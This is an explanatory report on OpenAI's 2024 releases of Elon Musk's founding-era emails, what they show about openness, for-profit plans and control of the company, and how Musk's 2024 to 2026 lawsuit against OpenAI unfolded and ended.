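# OpenAI's 2024 releases of Elon Musk's emails about control of the company

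## Background: OpenAI's founding, Musk's departure and the lawsuit

OpenAI is the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, helped found it as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that its leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own gain. Three batches of private messages between Musk and the other founders became public that year. OpenAI published a few emails in a blog post on March 5 (the March post), a much larger set came out as court exhibits in November (the court emails), and OpenAI published a second post on December 13 (the December post). The messages, most of them from 2015 to 2018, concern how open OpenAI meant to be with its research, whether it should become a for-profit company, and who would control that company.

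### The people

Besides Musk, the main people in the messages include Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Altman was running Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups, when he and Musk began to discuss an AI laboratory in 2015. He became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019 and still holds the post. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, took the same job at OpenAI, and is now its president. Sutskever, a computer scientist hired from Google, led OpenAI's research until he left in 2024.

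Shivon Zilis worked for Musk and acted as his liaison to OpenAI. Some of the most informative emails of 2017 are her reports to Musk on what the other founders were thinking. She sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023 and has four children with Musk. These ties are relevant when weighing her testimony at the 2026 trial, but they have little bearing on the emails, which she wrote years before the children were born.

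### From nonprofit to capped-profit company, 2015 to 2019

Musk was thinking about control before OpenAI existed. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes trial evidence that Altman asked him in 2015 for $30 million over five years, and that Musk answered, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical." He did not want to pay for something that later went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman replied with a plan for a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. The founders announced OpenAI that December. Musk told the jury in 2026 that he had wanted a "counterpoint" to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

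According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the founders had decided by 2017 that a nonprofit could not raise enough money or attract enough researchers to compete. They began to plan a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority equity and enough board seats to control the company at the start. The others would not agree, and the talks collapsed in September 2017. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. The public explanation was a possible conflict of interest with Tesla's AI work, but the trial evidence suggests he left because of the quarrel over control. According to Law360, he promised to keep paying the nonprofit's rent and to support it "in spirit".

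In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm after all, without Musk. Microsoft invested $13 billion in it between 2019 and 2023. Musk founded a competitor, the for-profit AI company xAI, in 2023.

### Nonprofit, C corp, public benefit corporation, capped-profit

The founders' emails switch between several kinds of company without explaining them, and much of the argument depends on the differences.

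A nonprofit has no shareholders. It can earn money and pay salaries, but it may not give its surplus to the people who run it, and it must use its assets for its stated purpose. Its board of directors controls it, and nobody can buy that control. It can accept donations but cannot offer investors a return, which is a drawback for a laboratory that needs billions of dollars.

A C corp, named after a subchapter of the US tax code, is the ordinary American corporation. Investors buy shares, shareholders elect the directors, and whoever holds a majority of the votes can eventually choose the board. The 2017 talks turned quickly to percentages because dividing up OpenAI's shares would also largely determine who controlled the artificial general intelligence (AGI) it hoped to build. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

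A public benefit corporation is also a for-profit company, with shares, investors and dividends. (The messages call it a "B-corp", which is actually the name of a private certification.) Its charter commits it to a stated public purpose, which its directors must balance against the shareholders' financial interests. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, shareholders can sue to enforce this balance but the public cannot, which makes the commitment weaker than it may sound.

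OpenAI designed the capped-profit company in 2019. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit, whose board kept control. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their stake, so an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI gave up this structure in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 percent.

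### The lawsuit, 2024 to 2026

Musk first sued on February 29, 2024, in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking a "founding agreement" to develop AI for the public's benefit and not for profit. No signed contract had that name, so Musk's lawyers had to piece the agreement together from emails and OpenAI's incorporation papers. This made the emails an obvious source of evidence for both sides. OpenAI published the March post five days after Musk sued. On June 11, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss the case, Musk withdrew the suit without giving a reason.

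Musk sued again on August 5, 2024, this time in the federal court for the Northern District of California, with claims that included fraud and racketeering. An amended complaint of November 14 added Microsoft as a defendant and antitrust claims over its alliance with OpenAI. The emails filed in court became public that month.

On November 29 Musk asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's restructuring until a trial could decide the case. OpenAI was then planning to release its for-profit arm from the nonprofit's control, a plan it dropped the following May. The December post appeared two weeks after Musk's request, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had ruled on it. According to Law360's running case page, *Musk v. Altman et al*, she indicated at a hearing on February 4, 2025, that she would probably deny the request. She denied it on March 4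 but offered an early trial on the central claims. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff as accepting the offer.

The judge set that trial for March 2026 and put the antitrust claims on hold, as Law360's *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* reported. In August 2025 she dismissed Musk's racketeering claims for good but let OpenAI go ahead with its counterclaims, the Daily Journal reported in *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). OpenAI accused Musk of harming its ability to raise money by making misleading attacks in the media and a sham $97.4 billion offer to buy the company.

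OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, which would have decided the case on the papers, without a trial. It argued that nobody had promised Musk a permanent nonprofit and that his money came without conditions. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in January 2026, after saying at a hearing that "there's plenty of evidence" to put before a jury, Law360 reported. She also found enough evidence that Microsoft knew of the alleged wrongdoing for jurors to consider the point, but dismissed the claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. At that stage a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could side with Musk, not whether he is right, but the ruling is the closest any court has come to a view on the substance of his case. The fight over evidence also brought out excerpts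 from Brockman's personal journal, which give a second, more private record of some of the events in the emails.

Shortly before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers divided it into two phases, liability first and remedies second, and limited the jury to advising her, as the Daily Journal explained in *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). On April 25, Musk dropped his fraud claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. His claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment remained, as did his claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it for that purpose. Musk therefore had to show that he had made his donations for such a purpose and that OpenAI had breached its duty to use them for that purpose.

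### The trial and the verdict

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders had enriched insiders by moving its staff and intellectual property into the for-profit company, leaving the nonprofit a "shell", in Michigan Public's account. Brockman's stake alone had reached $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had himself supported a for-profit company in 2017, had lost interest when he could not control it, and was now suing to hurt a competitor. They also said that his donations were not specific enough to create a trust and that OpenAI had spent the money years ago. The parties also tried to argue over AI safety, but Gonzalez Rogers excluded most of that argument. Outside the jury's hearing, she called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was building a for-profit AI company too, Law360 reported.

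Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay OpenAI's own nonprofit $134 billion or $150 billion, depending on the press account. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo the for-profit structure.

On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. and reached a verdict by 10:23. They found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge accepted the advisory verdict as the court's own and dismissed the claims the same day, including the one against Microsoft. "I think there is a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding," she said.

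The finding rests on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. Most reports simplify slightly by giving a single three-year limit. According to the American Bazaar, each count had its own cut-off, and OpenAI had to show that the harm Musk complained of came before August 5, 2021 for breach of charitable trust, August 5, 2022 for unjust enrichment, and November 14, 2021 for Microsoft's alleged part in the breach. Those dates fall two or three years before Musk filed the federal suit or, in Microsoft's case, before he added the company to it. Musk maintained that he had realised what was happening only in late 2022, around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion deal with OpenAI. That would have put all his claims in time, but the jury did not accept his account.

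The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke a promise to Musk. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) notes that, on the verdict form, jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether a charitable trust had ever existed or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him. Headlines saying the jury cleared OpenAI of the alleged breach therefore overstate the verdict, as would any claim that the court accepted OpenAI's reading of the emails.

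### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal may be difficult, because appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a trial court's findings of fact. Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge noted that whether the deadline had passed was a question of fact.

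It is unclear whether Musk has begun his appeal. The Decoder's headline says he is appealing, but the article reports only that he intends to. A week after the verdict, Swift (2026) wrote in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were still preparing an appeal. As of early December 2026, no known report shows that Musk has filed a notice of appeal. This may be because a losing party in federal court normally has to wait for a final judgment on the whole case before appealing, unless the judge allows an earlier appeal on part of it, and the antitrust claims were still open.

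On July 1 Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and everything else that has not reached final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported an order that could lead to the court considering the antitrust claims, but they doubted the claims would get far given the judge's evident scepticism.

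### The three releases

Each batch of messages came from one side of this dispute, and that side chose what went into it.

| Release | Date | Who published it | Who chose the contents | What they were trying to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March post | March 5, 2024 | OpenAI, on its website | OpenAI | Musk knew that OpenAI would need a for-profit company and would share less of its research over time |
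| Court emails | November 2024 | Musk's lawyers, as court exhibits | Musk's lawyers | Altman and the others won Musk's money and support by promising a nonprofit |
| December post | December 13, 2024 | OpenAI, on its website | OpenAI | Musk himself wanted a for-profit OpenAI, and left when he could not control it |

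## OpenAI's March 2024 post and the "Yup" email

"OpenAI and Elon Musk" (OpenAI, 2024), the March post, lists Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman, Sam Altman and Wojciech Zaremba as its authors. All five had helped found OpenAI, and Altman and Brockman were defendants in Musk's new lawsuit. The five wrote that they would ask the court to dismiss every claim, then gave their own history of the dispute.

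OpenAI's founders wrote in the post that they realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. They and Musk agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, but they did not agree to his terms for controlling it. Before he left, Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. The founders also wrote that Musk had understood that OpenAI's mission did not require it to open-source AGI, meaning to publish the software so that anyone could run and modify it.

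OpenAI backed this account with four emails or email threads, from November 2015, January 2016, February 2018 and December 2018. None is from 2017, so readers in March had only OpenAI's word for Musk's support for a for-profit company and his terms for joining it, the part of the story that helps OpenAI most.

### The $1 billion pledge

On November 22, 2015, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the blog post announcing the new laboratory. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk replied that evening that they needed "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide".

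When OpenAI quoted this passage in its March post, it left out a short sentence from the middle, "This is real." The full text is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation on the web forum LessWrong. Including the sentence would have helped OpenAI, because it makes the pledge harder to dismiss as publicity. The pledge was still partly publicity, since Musk was editing a launch announcement and wrote in the same email about the value of having the public root for OpenAI.

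The founders were soon budgeting for far less than a billion dollars. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) reports that in February 2016 Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years, with Altman giving $10 million a year and other donors $5 million. The total of $105 million was close to the figure Musk had thought would sound hopeless.

Musk did not reach his $60 million share of that either. In the March post, OpenAI put his total at less than $45 million and the other donors' at more than $90 million, which would make his part less than a third. Musk had written on X in 2023 that he gave $100 million, but under oath in 2026 he said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he gave this figure after Judge Gonzalez Rogers told him to answer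 the question. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt had kept asking whether he had contributed a billion dollars, and Musk had kept answering that he had contributed his reputation and his ideas.

Musk explained that he had begun to lose trust in the team around 2017. His last regular payment of $5 million came in May of that year, and he paid the rent on OpenAI's building until 2020, according to *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). The trial exhibits also support the March post's claim that Musk withheld money in the middle of the 2017 negotiations. In August 2017 Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, asked him whether to keep holding back the quarterly $5 million, and Musk told him to. According to the post, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, stepped in to cover salaries. The shortfall helps to explain why the others went looking for investors, but it has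 little bearing on whether the $38 million came with conditions, as Musk had to prove.

### The "Yup" email

On January 2, 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Musk received an email congratulating him on the landing of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket. The sender also mentioned interviews in which Musk and Altman had praised open-source AI. He presumed Musk realised that open-sourcing AI was not a "panacea that will somehow magically solve the safety problem", and argued that it might increase the danger to the world. He linked to "Should AI Be Open?", an essay published two weeks earlier on the blog Slate Star Codex, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments.

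OpenAI blacked out the writer's name in 2024. An unredacted copy became public with the 2026 trial, and both Internal Tech Emails (2026), a newsletter that reprints corporate emails from public records, and The Verge identify him as Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The warning came from the competitor OpenAI's founders feared most. Brockman testified that Musk was "very consistent and fixated" on Hassabis and had once asked at a dinner whether he was evil, according to *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*. Hassabis may have had a commercial interest in talking a new laboratory out of giving its work away, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is right.

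Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman six minutes later. Sutskever read the essay as a warning about a "hard takeoff", a hypothetical event in which an AI system reaches roughly human ability and then improves so quickly that it leaves everyone else far behind within days or even hours. If such a takeoff is possible, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then by publishing everything OpenAI would do the difficult research for anybody, including someone unscrupulous with an enormous amount of hardware. That person could skip the extra work that safety requires and build the unsafe version, and the takeoff would be too fast for anyone else to catch up.

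The argument is in tension with one of OpenAI's early reasons for spreading AI widely, which was that many systems of about equal strength would keep any one bad actor in check. This would work only if the systems stayed about equal.

Sutskever accepted much of the point. He wrote that it would be sensible for OpenAI to become "less open" as it came nearer to its goal. The company's name, he said, meant that everybody should share in "the fruits of AI", but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the near future, and perhaps longer, because it would help OpenAI recruit. Musk's full reply, five minutes later, was "Yup".

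OpenAI's March post quoted this exchange but replaced the parenthesis with three dots. OpenAI did not conceal the missing words, since it attached the whole email and journalists quoted them that week. Still, the cut changes the sense. Sutskever had described OpenAI sharing everything at first and less later on, but in the shortened version he seems to give standing permission to keep the science private. The post also left out his opening sentence about the takeoff, so anyone who read only the body of the post would not have learned that the reason for secrecy was safety.

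### What Musk had agreed to

Musk's one-word reply, "Yup," is weak evidence that he agreed with any particular claim in the paragraph he was answering. He may have been agreeing with the takeoff argument, with Sutskever's account of the name, or with the paragraph's general point. Based on "Yup" alone, OpenAI's claim that he "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" would be a plausible guess, but other messages give it considerably more support.

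In June 2015, six months before OpenAI's launch, Altman proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all." That November, Altman suggested that the bylaws require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected to other parts of the plan but not to that one.

Other evidence from those weeks supports Musk. He wanted to call the laboratory "Freemind" to convey that its digital intelligence would be "freely available to all", unlike DeepMind's. On December 8 he drafted an opening for the launch announcement, writing that OpenAI's philosophy was "to disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible" so that its power would not be "overly concentrated". Altman kept the wording about dissemination almost unchanged. That wording is probably the best evidence for Musk's case,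 because a promise to spread the technology goes further than Sutskever's promise to spread its fruits.

But Musk's draft does not mention source code or published research, and a company can spread a technology widely by selling access to it or giving some of it away. OpenAI relied on that reading in the March post, citing the free version of ChatGPT and users such as the government of Albania. The founders' incorporation papers also committed OpenAI only to seek to share its technology "for the public benefit when applicable". And Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talent, much as Sutskever wrote in parentheses a month later.

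The clearest exchange dates from March 2016, when a fact-checker at *Wired* asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman sent Musk his proposed answer to make sure it matched what Musk would say. He wrote that giving the research away seemed best in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He also wrote that OpenAI would always give away the benefits. Musk answered, "Sounds good." This is much better evidence than "Yup" because the question was specific and Musk had been asked to check an answer meant for publication.

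On April 2, 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles. In it, OpenAI said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Musk, who had left the board by then, replied within the hour that it sounded fine.

So Musk cannot have thought that OpenAI had promised to open-source everything forever. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Savitt told the jury in his opening statement that there was no record of any such promise, and the published messages support his claim. Musk had already approved both Sutskever's email and the answer to *Wired* by May 2016, when the donations to OpenAI listed among the trial exhibits begin.

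However, Musk had accepted less than OpenAI might like. Nobody in these messages said how close to AGI the laboratory had to be before it became less open, or what it would owe the public after that. Sutskever's email, the *Wired* answer and the draft Charter also all give danger as the reason for becoming less open. Someone who agrees to secrecy for safety may not have agreed to secrecy for commercial advantage.

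In September 2020, long before he sued, Musk wrote on social media that OpenAI's decision to give Microsoft an exclusive licence to its language model GPT-3 seemed "like the opposite of open". Altman texted him that OpenAI needed many billions of dollars to compete with DeepMind and could still offer the model to everyone through its own paid service. Musk replied that it was unwise to be, or at least to appear, hypocritical, and added, "At least change the name."

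His later statements about that name are harder to defend, because Sutskever had told him in 2016 that it meant something else and Musk had agreed. In February 2023 he posted that OpenAI was "created as an open source" company, which was why he had called it "Open" AI, as Fortune (2023) reported. On the witness stand he again said that the name "means open source".

Savitt questioned Musk about the "Yup" email on April 30, 2026, and asked whether Musk's company xAI had open-sourced the advanced versions of its own model, Grok. "No, but it will," Musk said (Robertson, 2026). According to KTVU's *Live updates*, OpenAI's lawyers argued in closing that if Musk really believed AGI had to come from an open-source nonprofit, he would have set up xAI as one. This is a fair challenge to his sincerity, but what Musk did with xAI in 2023 is weak evidence of what the founders agreed in 2016.

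### Tesla as a "cash cow"

On February 1, 2018, Musk forwarded Sutskever and Brockman an email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". The March post quoted the phrase without naming its writer. The court emails identified him as Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired away in June 2017 to work on Tesla's computer vision. Musk had just told the others that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure, and had asked Karpathy what made sense.

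Karpathy began with the cost of competing. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power, and might now be spending half a billion dollars a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made roughly $20 billion in annual profit and could easily afford that. He suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. The core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s, and anyone could quickly copy a published improvement, so clever ideas gave a small laboratory no lasting advantage. OpenAI was burning cash and had no way to raise money on Google's scale.

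Karpathy thought that turning OpenAI into a for-profit company would probably bring in investment, but building a product from scratch would take a long time and distract from research, and investors might push the work in the wrong direction. Tesla already had a business. He compared its cars, with their supply chain and onboard computers, to the first stage of a rocket. The second stage would be full self-driving, which OpenAI's researchers could help Tesla achieve in perhaps two or three years. Tesla would then sell many more cars and spend the revenue on AI. He doubted that Apple or Amazon would work as a parent because their company cultures were incompatible with OpenAI's.

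Musk forwarded the email four hours after receiving it and called it "exactly right". He wrote that Tesla was "the only path that could even hope to hold a candle to Google", and that even then the chance was small. Karpathy worked for Tesla and Musk ran it, so neither was neutral about the idea.

The email is solid evidence that Musk wanted to bring OpenAI under Tesla. It is weaker evidence for the claim in OpenAI's heading, that he recognised the need for "a for-profit entity", because Karpathy mentioned an independent for-profit mainly to explain why it might fail. But Tesla is itself a for-profit company, so Musk was plainly willing in 2018 to have a business fund OpenAI's work and, to some extent, direct it.

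Karpathy also made a point about openness that OpenAI did not use in its March post. He wrote that if OpenAI could not seriously compete but kept doing its research in the open, it might be "making things worse" by helping Google "for free". This was an argument for secrecy based on competition, not safety, and Musk endorsed the email that contained it. Musk was probably thinking mainly about Tesla, so his endorsement is weak evidence of a considered view on publishing, but it does make it harder to argue that he thought only danger could justify secrecy. An hour before Karpathy's email, by contrast, Brockman had told Musk that part of OpenAI's moral advantage lay in keeping other laboratories "honest and open via leading by example".

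### "Billions per year immediately or forget it"

Musk wrote the last of the four emails on December 26, 2018, ten months after leaving the board. He told Sutskever and Brockman that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside DeepMind and Google was "0%. Not 1%." Several hundred million dollars would not be enough, he wrote: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX, and ended by saying he hoped he was wrong.

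Musk wrote that humanity's future was "unfortunately" in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI redacted. The copy released at the trial gives the name as "Demis". OpenAI published only Musk's message in March, but The Verge has since summarised the rest of the exchange. Altman replied that OpenAI had a good way to get the capital but was moving too slowly, and asked to meet. "None of us want to be Bezos here!" he wrote. Musk told Altman that he should overestimate competitors but was doing the opposite, and they arranged to meet in Puerto Rico that week.

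The email leaves little doubt that Musk thought OpenAI needed more money than any charity was likely to raise. He did not mention a legal structure, but he knew what Altman had in mind, because Altman had sent him the terms for a for-profit partnership four months earlier. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company the following March.

### The reception in March 2024

Much of the press accepted OpenAI's account of the emails. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk had "signed off" on the idea that OpenAI would not build open-source software for AGI. VentureBeat more carefully wrote that "open" did not necessarily mean "open source". Gizmodo went furthest, concluding that the word had "never meant open-sourced at all". That is wrong about the early years, when Sutskever thought OpenAI should share everything and Brockman was preparing to tell *Wired* that giving the research away was the best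 course for now.

TheWrap's *After Elon Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, a commentary from the same week, gave a less friendly reading of the parenthesis that OpenAI had cut from its quotation, concluding that OpenAI's openness had been "mostly a recruiting tactic". Sutskever's words can easily be read that way, and they are embarrassing for a laboratory that had presented its openness as a public service. Brockman's answer to *Wired* suggests that recruitment was not the only motive, but unlike Sutskever, he was writing for publication.

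Musk replied on X the next day. He offered to drop the lawsuit if OpenAI changed its name to ClosedAI.

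## The court emails of November 2024

The largest of the three batches came from Musk's side. His lawyers filed an expanded complaint in federal court in Oakland on the night of November 14, 2024, according to Reuters' *Musk expands lawsuit against OpenAI, adding Microsoft and antitrust claims* (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the complaint had grown from 83 pages and 15 claims to 107 pages and 26 claims. Marc Toberoff, one of the lawyers, attached the messages as numbered exhibits to his declaration. Zilis, who wrote several of the most informative messages, had joined the suit as a plaintiff, so lawyers for two of the correspondents, Musk and Zilis, were choosing which messages to release against the others.

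OpenAI rejected the claims the next day and linked to a collection of emails that it said showed Musk's earlier support for a for-profit company. The collection was presumably the March post, which contained nothing from 2017. The new exhibits covered the 2017 break in detail.

Musk's lawyers sometimes described a message in a way that its full text does not support, so it helps to read the emails alongside Toberoff and Parkkinen's *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024).

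The most convenient copy of the messages is *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The LessWrong user habryka assembled it after finding no readable compilation online. An AI model transcribed the emails, and habryka at first advised people to check the originals before quoting them. After one reader objected angrily that unchecked quotations lose their warnings as they spread, habryka compared every email with its source. The AI had corrected one of Altman's typos and left out one email from a tangled thread. The archive now also includes the messages from OpenAI's two posts, each marked with a paperclip symbol. Messages without one come from the court documents unless a note gives another source.

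### Altman's plan for five governors

The earliest exhibit is an email from May 25, 2015, in which Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman suggested that the technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit", and that the staff would get start-up-like pay if the project worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

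Altman sent a fuller plan on June 24. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would govern the foundation and decide what that phrase meant when it wasn't obvious. He proposed Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Researchers would receive a salary and Y Combinator equity, so their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk replied that night, "Agree on all." The exchange became Exhibit 5 at the 2026 trial, according to The Verge (2026).

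The plan is good evidence that Altman offered Musk a charity that no single person would run. It is weaker evidence for the conditions that Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen, attached to it. They wrote that Musk agreed to help provided that OpenAI distributed its research openly, but Musk's three-word reply set no conditions, and they left out Altman's sentence about deciding over time what to open-source.

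The lawyers also quoted a statement that Musk drafted in April 2016 for a *New York Times* columnist. He wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI because AI's power should be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person", an argument his co-founders made against him in September 2017.

### The Microsoft offer

On September 16, 2016, Altman sent Musk draft terms from Microsoft. OpenAI would pay $10 million for $60 million of computing on Microsoft's cloud service over three years. In return, it would also evaluate Microsoft's AI tools, promote them to other researchers and developers, and take part in joint publicity. Musk answered that the terms "made me feel nauseous". He was willing to let Microsoft donate spare computing time, but wanted no contract and no duty to "evangelize". Altman replied that he had reacted the same way and that Microsoft had already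 agreed to drop the clause.

Four days later Musk's aide Sam Teller reported a new version "for a full $50m", with no promotion and either side free to leave at any time. Musk's lawyers describe this as a higher price that was still below the market rate. Musk approved it as long as Microsoft did not use the deal in its marketing. Toberoff and Parkkinen presented the episode as an early sign that Microsoft's values and OpenAI's did not align. In the emails, though, Musk objected to advertising for Microsoft and being tied to it, not to a large company supplying a nonprofit with discounted computing.

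### Seven questions, August 28, 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders were planning a for-profit company. On July 20 Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a progress report that listed "Designing the for-profit structure" and merger talks with Cerebras, an AI chip maker, among the coming tasks. Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen, cited the line about the for-profit structure as the origin of a scheme that they said Altman and Brockman later carried out secretly. They did not mention that Sutskever had sent the report to Musk.

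Just after midnight on August 28, Zilis wrote to Musk about a weekend conversation with Brockman and Sutskever. She summarized it as seven open questions and stressed that she was relaying what she had heard, not arguing for it. The questions were how much control Musk needed at the start, how long he would keep it, how many hours he would work, what he would do in them, whether his control should match his hours, how to divide the equity and how much money to raise.

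Brockman and Sutskever would accept "near full control" for Musk if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company, though they wanted some way to overrule him if everyone else disagreed. They would not accept more control for less time, because they feared he would lack the context to make good decisions. Brockman still leaned towards equal equity shares, which Zilis thought was wrong. She guessed that he and Sutskever would settle for stakes somewhat above a tenth of Musk's. They also wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start, since a data centre alone might cost $100 million.

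Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI if the company created it. Musk's power would have to pass to a wider group after two or three years, whatever had happened to the other founders by then.

Musk answered seven minutes later. He called it "very annoying" and told Zilis to "encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough."

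Her email is second-hand, and she was working for Musk when she wrote it. But she had little reason to invent concessions by the other side, and the later messages fit her account. In her account, the disagreement was over how Musk's control would end, and nobody was defending the nonprofit.

### "Honest Thoughts"

The talks resumed anyway. Musk put a board-seat proposal in writing in mid-September, and OpenAI published it in the December post. On September 20 at 2:08 PM, Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He wrote that he and Brockman had been about to make a final commitment when they realised they had been hiding several concerns because they feared losing Musk and Altman as partners.

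They objected that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever his intentions. He had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI, but also that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job. They concluded that control mattered to him more than he admitted, and that he might keep it when the time came to give it up.

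Musk had apparently argued that Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman's ability to leave was protection enough. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter more than any individual in it, and a resignation would no longer stop anything. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would create an "AGI dictatorship". They therefore thought it was a bad idea to design a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, when they could design a different one.

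Sutskever and Brockman did not describe the alternative structure, which is the main gap in their argument. They also noticed the danger of Musk keeping control very late, after weeks of bargaining over a structure that allowed it. Their reasoning is otherwise sound, because a promise to give up power later is worth little if nobody can enforce it, and the AGI they were trying to build would have made it harder to enforce.

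They also worried, though less, that if Musk bought Cerebras through Tesla, the chips would belong to a company with a duty to its shareholders rather than to OpenAI's mission.

Their list of concerns about Altman was shorter and more personal. They wrote that they had not been able to fully trust his judgements because "we don't understand your cost function", a machine learning term for the quantity a system learns to minimise. They meant that they did not know what he wanted. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also asked how it connected to his political goals. In the same email, they praised him for standing his ground on AGI control when they were ready to sweep the question "under the rug". They thought the nonprofit had worked because he was a real counterweight to Musk.

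They also admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that they had not pushed on control because they thought their equity was good enough. They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they don't really believe they will build AGI. They offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire, and asked all four to meet that day.

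The two sides released copies that differ by a few characters, though the difference doesn't affect the argument. In the court version, Sutskever refers to a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", a promise not to recruit colleagues away. OpenAI's version has "(even the non-solicit agreement)" instead. One LessWrong reader spotted the difference, and another bet that the court's wording was the original.

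### The replies

Musk answered at 2:17 PM, nine minutes after the email arrived, and called it "the final straw". He told them to either go off on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". At 3:08 PM he added that he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman replied at 9:17 the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

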